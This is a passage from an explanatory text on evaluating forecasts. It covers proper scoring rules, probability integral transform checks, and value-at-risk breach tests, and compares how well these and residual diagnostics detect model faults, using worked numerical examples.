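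In an article for the software company Timberlake, Castle and Hendry suggest using a robust forecast, one that adapts quickly to a new level, as insurance. If this forecast differs a lot from the model's, the forecaster should check for a break. In this example, the random-walk forecast minus the model's forecast equals the model's latest error, so their advice amounts to watching the residuals.

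One large error is not enough to tell whether a change will last. *Robust approaches to forecasting* considers both lasting shifts and one-off impulses or measurement errors in the latest data. If the jump of 3 was a one-off, the old model's next forecast has a mean squared error of 1 and the random walk's has 11. If the shift lasts, these become 10 and 2. The average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of 3.5 in both cases, which makes it a reasonable choice until the next observation arrives.

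## Could scoring intervals and whole distributions out of sample replace residual tests?

RMSE measures only how far the central forecast misses, so it can't show whether a model has the right variance or tails. Instead of testing residuals, a forecaster can have each model predict an interval or a whole probability distribution and score that on the holdout. A model that ignores changing variance or fat tails then gets a worse score, and the penalty depends on how much the fault matters. The method doesn't require residuals, so it works for any source of forecasts, including a neural network or a panel of experts. The score also reflects estimation error and changes after the training data end, which residual tests miss.

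Out-of-sample scores for intervals and whole distributions are a good replacement for RMSE, but a weaker one for residual tests. A score ranks the candidate models without showing whether the best one is adequate, and it needs a long holdout to detect small faults. A full check of distribution forecasts also includes a test for independence, which is a form of residual test.

### Three scores

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats a score as a reward, so higher is better. The scores below use the opposite convention, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes as the one used in most recent work.

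The logarithmic score is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome y. For a normal forecast with mean μ and variance h, it is

½ ln(2πh) + (y − μ)²/(2h)

which is half the QLIKE loss plus a constant.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

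Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The CRPS has the same units as the series and equals the absolute error for a point forecast, so forecasters can use it to compare point forecasts with distributions.

The interval score applies to a central interval from l to u that should miss with probability a:

(u − l) + (2/a) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

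For a 95% interval, a is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 for each unit of distance outside the interval. A narrower interval improves the score, but a miss is heavily penalized.

### Why honest probabilities score best

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe. Suppose a forecaster knows that the outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and considers stating a different standard deviation. The table gives the average scores.

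| Stated standard deviation | Logarithmic | CRPS | 95% interval score | Density at the outcome (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.61 | 8.88 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.56 | 4.68 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.66 | 7.84 | 0.18 |

The first three scores are proper, and all are best at the true value of 1. The last column uses the density without its logarithm, and a forecaster can improve that score by claiming almost no uncertainty.

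Gneiting and Raftery show how the wrong score can mislead a forecaster, using 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure from a set of five weather simulations. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the simulations implied, so the forecaster had to widen the distributions. The best multiplier for the spread was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the logarithmic score. It was 0.05 under the plain density, which would have made the forecasts far too confident.

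Proper scores can still rank incorrect forecasts differently. In the table, the CRPS is lower for a standard deviation of 0.5 than for 2, while the other two proper scores are lower for 2. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) show in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that no ranking of incorrect distributions can suit every user, although every user would do at least as well with the correct distribution. The forecaster should therefore choose a score that reflects the forecast's use. Someone who cares mostly about large losses can use the weighted scores in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), which emphasise a chosen region such as a tail.

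Some quantities have no proper score of their own. One is expected shortfall, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds a stated limit. In *Estimation and Inference for the Joint Autoregressive Quantile-Expected Shortfall Model*, Cai, Tan and He (2026) note that no loss function reaches its minimum at the correct expected shortfall when the shortfall is scored alone, but some do when it is scored together with the limit. *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses such a joint loss, alongside the logarithmic score and a separate score for the limit.

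### A calm day and a turbulent day

In the earlier GARCH example, the model's 95% interval is ±1.39 on a calm day and ±3.10 on the day after a shock of 4. A model with constant variance gives ±1.96 on both days. Suppose the outcomes are 0.5 on the calm day and −2.5 on the day after the shock. The constant interval misses the second outcome by 0.54, so its score for that day is 3.92 + 40 × 0.54 = 25.52.

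| Interval score | Constant variance | GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| Calm day, outcome 0.5 | 3.92 | 2.77 |
| Turbulent day, outcome −2.5 | 25.52 | 6.20 |
| Calm day, average over possible outcomes | 3.97 | 3.31 |
| Turbulent day, average over possible outcomes | 10.46 | 7.39 |

The GARCH interval has the better average score on both days, a difference that RMSE doesn't measure. But a single day is very weak evidence. On about 80% of days as turbulent as this one, the outcome is close enough to zero that the narrower constant interval scores better. The GARCH model's advantage comes from the other 20%.

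The interval score also reveals faults that average coverage hides. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series whose variance depends on its last value, and compared three kinds of 95% interval:

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the true mean and variance at each step | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same fixed interval every time | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
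| Narrowest on average for 95% coverage | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third interval is narrow on average because it shrinks to a single point when the variance is highest, which is when the user most needs a wide interval.

### The probability integral transform

Diebold and colleagues offer a way to check whether a forecast distribution is right, without comparing it with a rival. For each outcome, the forecaster calculates

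zₜ = Fₜ(yₜ)

which is the probability that the forecast gave to a value no higher than the one that occurred. This is the probability integral transform (PIT). If the forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an outcome of 1.28 has a PIT of 0.90.

If the forecasts are correct, one outcome in ten falls below the forecast's 10th percentile, one in ten between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. The PITs are therefore uniform between 0 and 1. For one-step-ahead forecasts, they are also independent, because a correct forecast already uses all the information in the past, and so the next PIT is uniform whatever the earlier ones were.

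Forecasters check uniformity with a histogram, which should be flat. A U shape means that too many outcomes fall in the tails, usually because the forecast distributions are too narrow. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the forecast uses 0.7, the lowest and highest tenths of the forecast distribution each contain 18% of outcomes instead of 10%. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a slope indicates bias. Fat-tailed outcomes with the right variance produce a "butterfly" shape, with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end.

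A flat histogram of the probability integral transforms (PITs) does not show that they are independent. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 values from a GARCH(1,1) with t-distributed innovations, used the first half to fit four forecasts, and tested them on the second half. To check independence, they plotted the autocorrelations of the PITs and of their squared deviations from the mean.

| Forecast | Histogram | Autocorrelation in the squares |
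|---|---|---|
| The same normal distribution every day | Butterfly | Strong |
| The overall distribution of the first half, every day | Almost flat | Strong |
| GARCH with normal innovations | Slight butterfly | None |
| GARCH with t innovations | Flat | None |

The second forecast has almost the right distribution on average but ignores changes in volatility, as a conformal interval can, and this shows up only in the autocorrelations. The results were similar for daily S&P 500 returns from 1979 to 1995. A fixed normal distribution failed both checks. A normal GARCH model removed the dependence but left a slight butterfly shape in the histogram, which t innovations improved slightly.

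The second check is a residual diagnostic run on the holdout. For a normal forecast, the PIT is Φ(eₜ/σₜ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, eₜ the forecast error and σₜ the forecast standard deviation. This puts the standardised forecast error on a scale from 0 to 1, so testing the PITs for autocorrelation is much like running a Ljung-Box test on the standardised errors, and testing the PITs' squared deviations is much like running a McLeod-Li test. *A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain-Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019) checks distribution and dependence in one test, without assuming a particular form for the dependence.

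Like forecast errors, PITs from forecasts made several steps ahead are dependent even when the model is right. For two-step forecasts, Diebold and colleagues suggest testing the odd-numbered and even-numbered PITs separately, each at half the usual significance level.

### Counting breaches

Banks use a simpler check on a single quantile. A bank's 99% value at risk is the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days, and each day with a larger loss counts as a breach. Over 250 trading days, a correct model has 2.5 breaches on average.

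The standard test of this rate comes from Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995). For N breaches in T days, with a stated rate p and an observed rate p̂ = N/T, the statistic is

2[N ln(p̂/p) + (T − N) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))]

If the stated rate is right, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom. With 250 days and a stated rate of 1%, seven breaches give 5.50, above the 5% critical value of 3.84, while six give 3.56. The test therefore rejects a model for understating risk only if there are seven or more breaches. It also rejects a model with no breaches as too cautious, although a correct model has none in 8% of years.

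Bank regulators use the same count. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* puts a model with up to four breaches in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone and ten or more in a red zone. A bank whose model is in the amber or red zone must hold more capital. The table shows how often a model would reach each threshold in 250 days. The row for 1.5% is a binomial calculation, and the other rows follow from the Committee's probabilities.

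| True breach rate | 5 or more (amber or red) | 7 or more (Kupiec) | 10 or more (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5% | 32.2% | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 56.1% | 23.6% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 87.2% | 62.5% | 22.1% |

A true rate of 1.5% means 50% more breaches than the bank states, yet Kupiec's test detects it in only one year out of twelve. The bank would need about 3,500 days of data, or 14 years, for an 80% chance of detecting it. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports that even for a true rate of 3%, the chance of detection is only 65% with one year of data and about 90% with two.

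When the innovations follow the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom used earlier, losses breach a normal 99% limit 1.5% of the time. A Jarque-Bera test on 250 standardised residuals from that distribution would usually reject normality, because it uses the size of every residual. The breach count records only whether each loss exceeded the limit.

### Clustered breaches

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the breaches. To check the order, Christoffersen proposed comparing how often a breach follows another breach with how often one follows a day without a breach. If breaches are independent, the two rates are equal. The likelihood-ratio statistic for this comparison also has a critical value of 3.84.

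Suppose a bank has four breaches in 250 days. In the table, only their timing changes.

| Timing of the four breaches | Kupiec statistic | Christoffersen statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Months apart | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Four days in a row | 0.77 | 23.5 |
| Every other day for a week | 0.77 | 0.13 |

Four breaches in a row pass Kupiec's test easily and would leave the bank in the green zone. They fail Christoffersen's test by a wide margin, because another breach followed three of the four breaches but only one of the 245 ordinary days. Campbell argues that a run of losses like this may strain a bank more than a larger number of losses spread evenly over time.

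But in the last row, the test misses an obvious cluster of four breaches in a week because it compares only adjacent days. Changing variance usually produces clusters with gaps. In the GARCH example, a constant 99% limit has only a 7% chance of a breach on the day after a shock of 4, so most years would have no two breaches in a row. An ARCH-LM test on the same data would use the size of all 250 residuals instead of the timing of two or three breaches.

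*Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* (Clements and Taylor, 2003) also found Christoffersen's test inappropriate when volatility has a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day. *Consistent Backtesting* (2025) proposes tests that cover many lags and give more weight to recent ones. The special case with equal weights is a Box-Pierce-type statistic, so here too the holdout check is a form of residual test.

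### Scores or residual tests?

The AR(1) and AR(2) example allows a direct comparison of power. Suppose both models state normal distributions with the correct variance for their own errors. The AR(2)'s logarithmic score is better by ½ ln(1.0417) = 0.020 on average, and the difference on any one day has a standard deviation of 0.20. This ratio of about one to ten is the same as for squared errors, so scoring the whole distribution makes the missing lag no easier to detect. With 200 observations, the chances of detecting it at the 5% level are:

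| Method | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano test on logarithmic scores, 200 holdout forecasts | 30% |
| Ljung-Box test over 5 lags, 200 residuals | 60% |
| Test of the second AR coefficient, 200 observations | 82% |

Even the 30% in the first row assumes that both models' coefficients are known.

Residual tests can also reveal a fault that all the candidates share, whereas a score only compares the candidates with each other. If they all have constant variance, one will still score best, and the ranking will give no reason to try a GARCH model, though autocorrelation in the squared residuals would. Residual tests also narrow down the fault, while a poor score could be due to the mean, the variance, the tails or bad luck. The PIT histogram lies somewhere between a score and a residual test. Diebold and colleagues point out that if the PITs are independent but not uniform,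 the forecaster can use the histogram to correct later forecasts.

Scores are better than residual tests at showing whether a fault matters. The residual autocorrelation of 0.02 in 100,000 readings, which decisively fails a Ljung-Box test, would worsen the logarithmic score by only 0.0002. Scores also suit forecasts that don't come from a fitted model, such as surveys of professional forecasters, and forecasters can directly score the quantity someone needs. The shop that orders four weeks' stock at a time should score its forecasts of four-week totals, because the autocorrelation that makes its stock too low would barely affect weekly scores.

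Recent studies often use both scores and residual tests. *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025) sets out the logarithmic score and the CRPS alongside PIT plots and tests of whether breaches are independent. Lian and colleagues report losses and residual autocorrelations for their volatility forecasts, and check the in-sample residuals and the rolling forecast errors separately. Their LSTM trained on the original series had both the lowest squared error and the best QLIKE. Cai and colleagues developed a portmanteau test, related to Ljung-Box, for expected shortfall models. It had more power than existing tests in their simulations.

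How far scores can replace residual tests depends mostly on the length of the holdout. With 24 monthly forecasts and ten bars in the PIT histogram, each bar should contain 2.4 outcomes on average, but even if the model is correct, one bar can easily be empty while another contains five. With so few forecasts, the forecaster has to rely on the residuals to check the variance and tails. With the 4,298 days that Diebold and colleagues held out for the S&P 500, the forecaster can check nearly everything on new data, as long as the checks include a test for independence.
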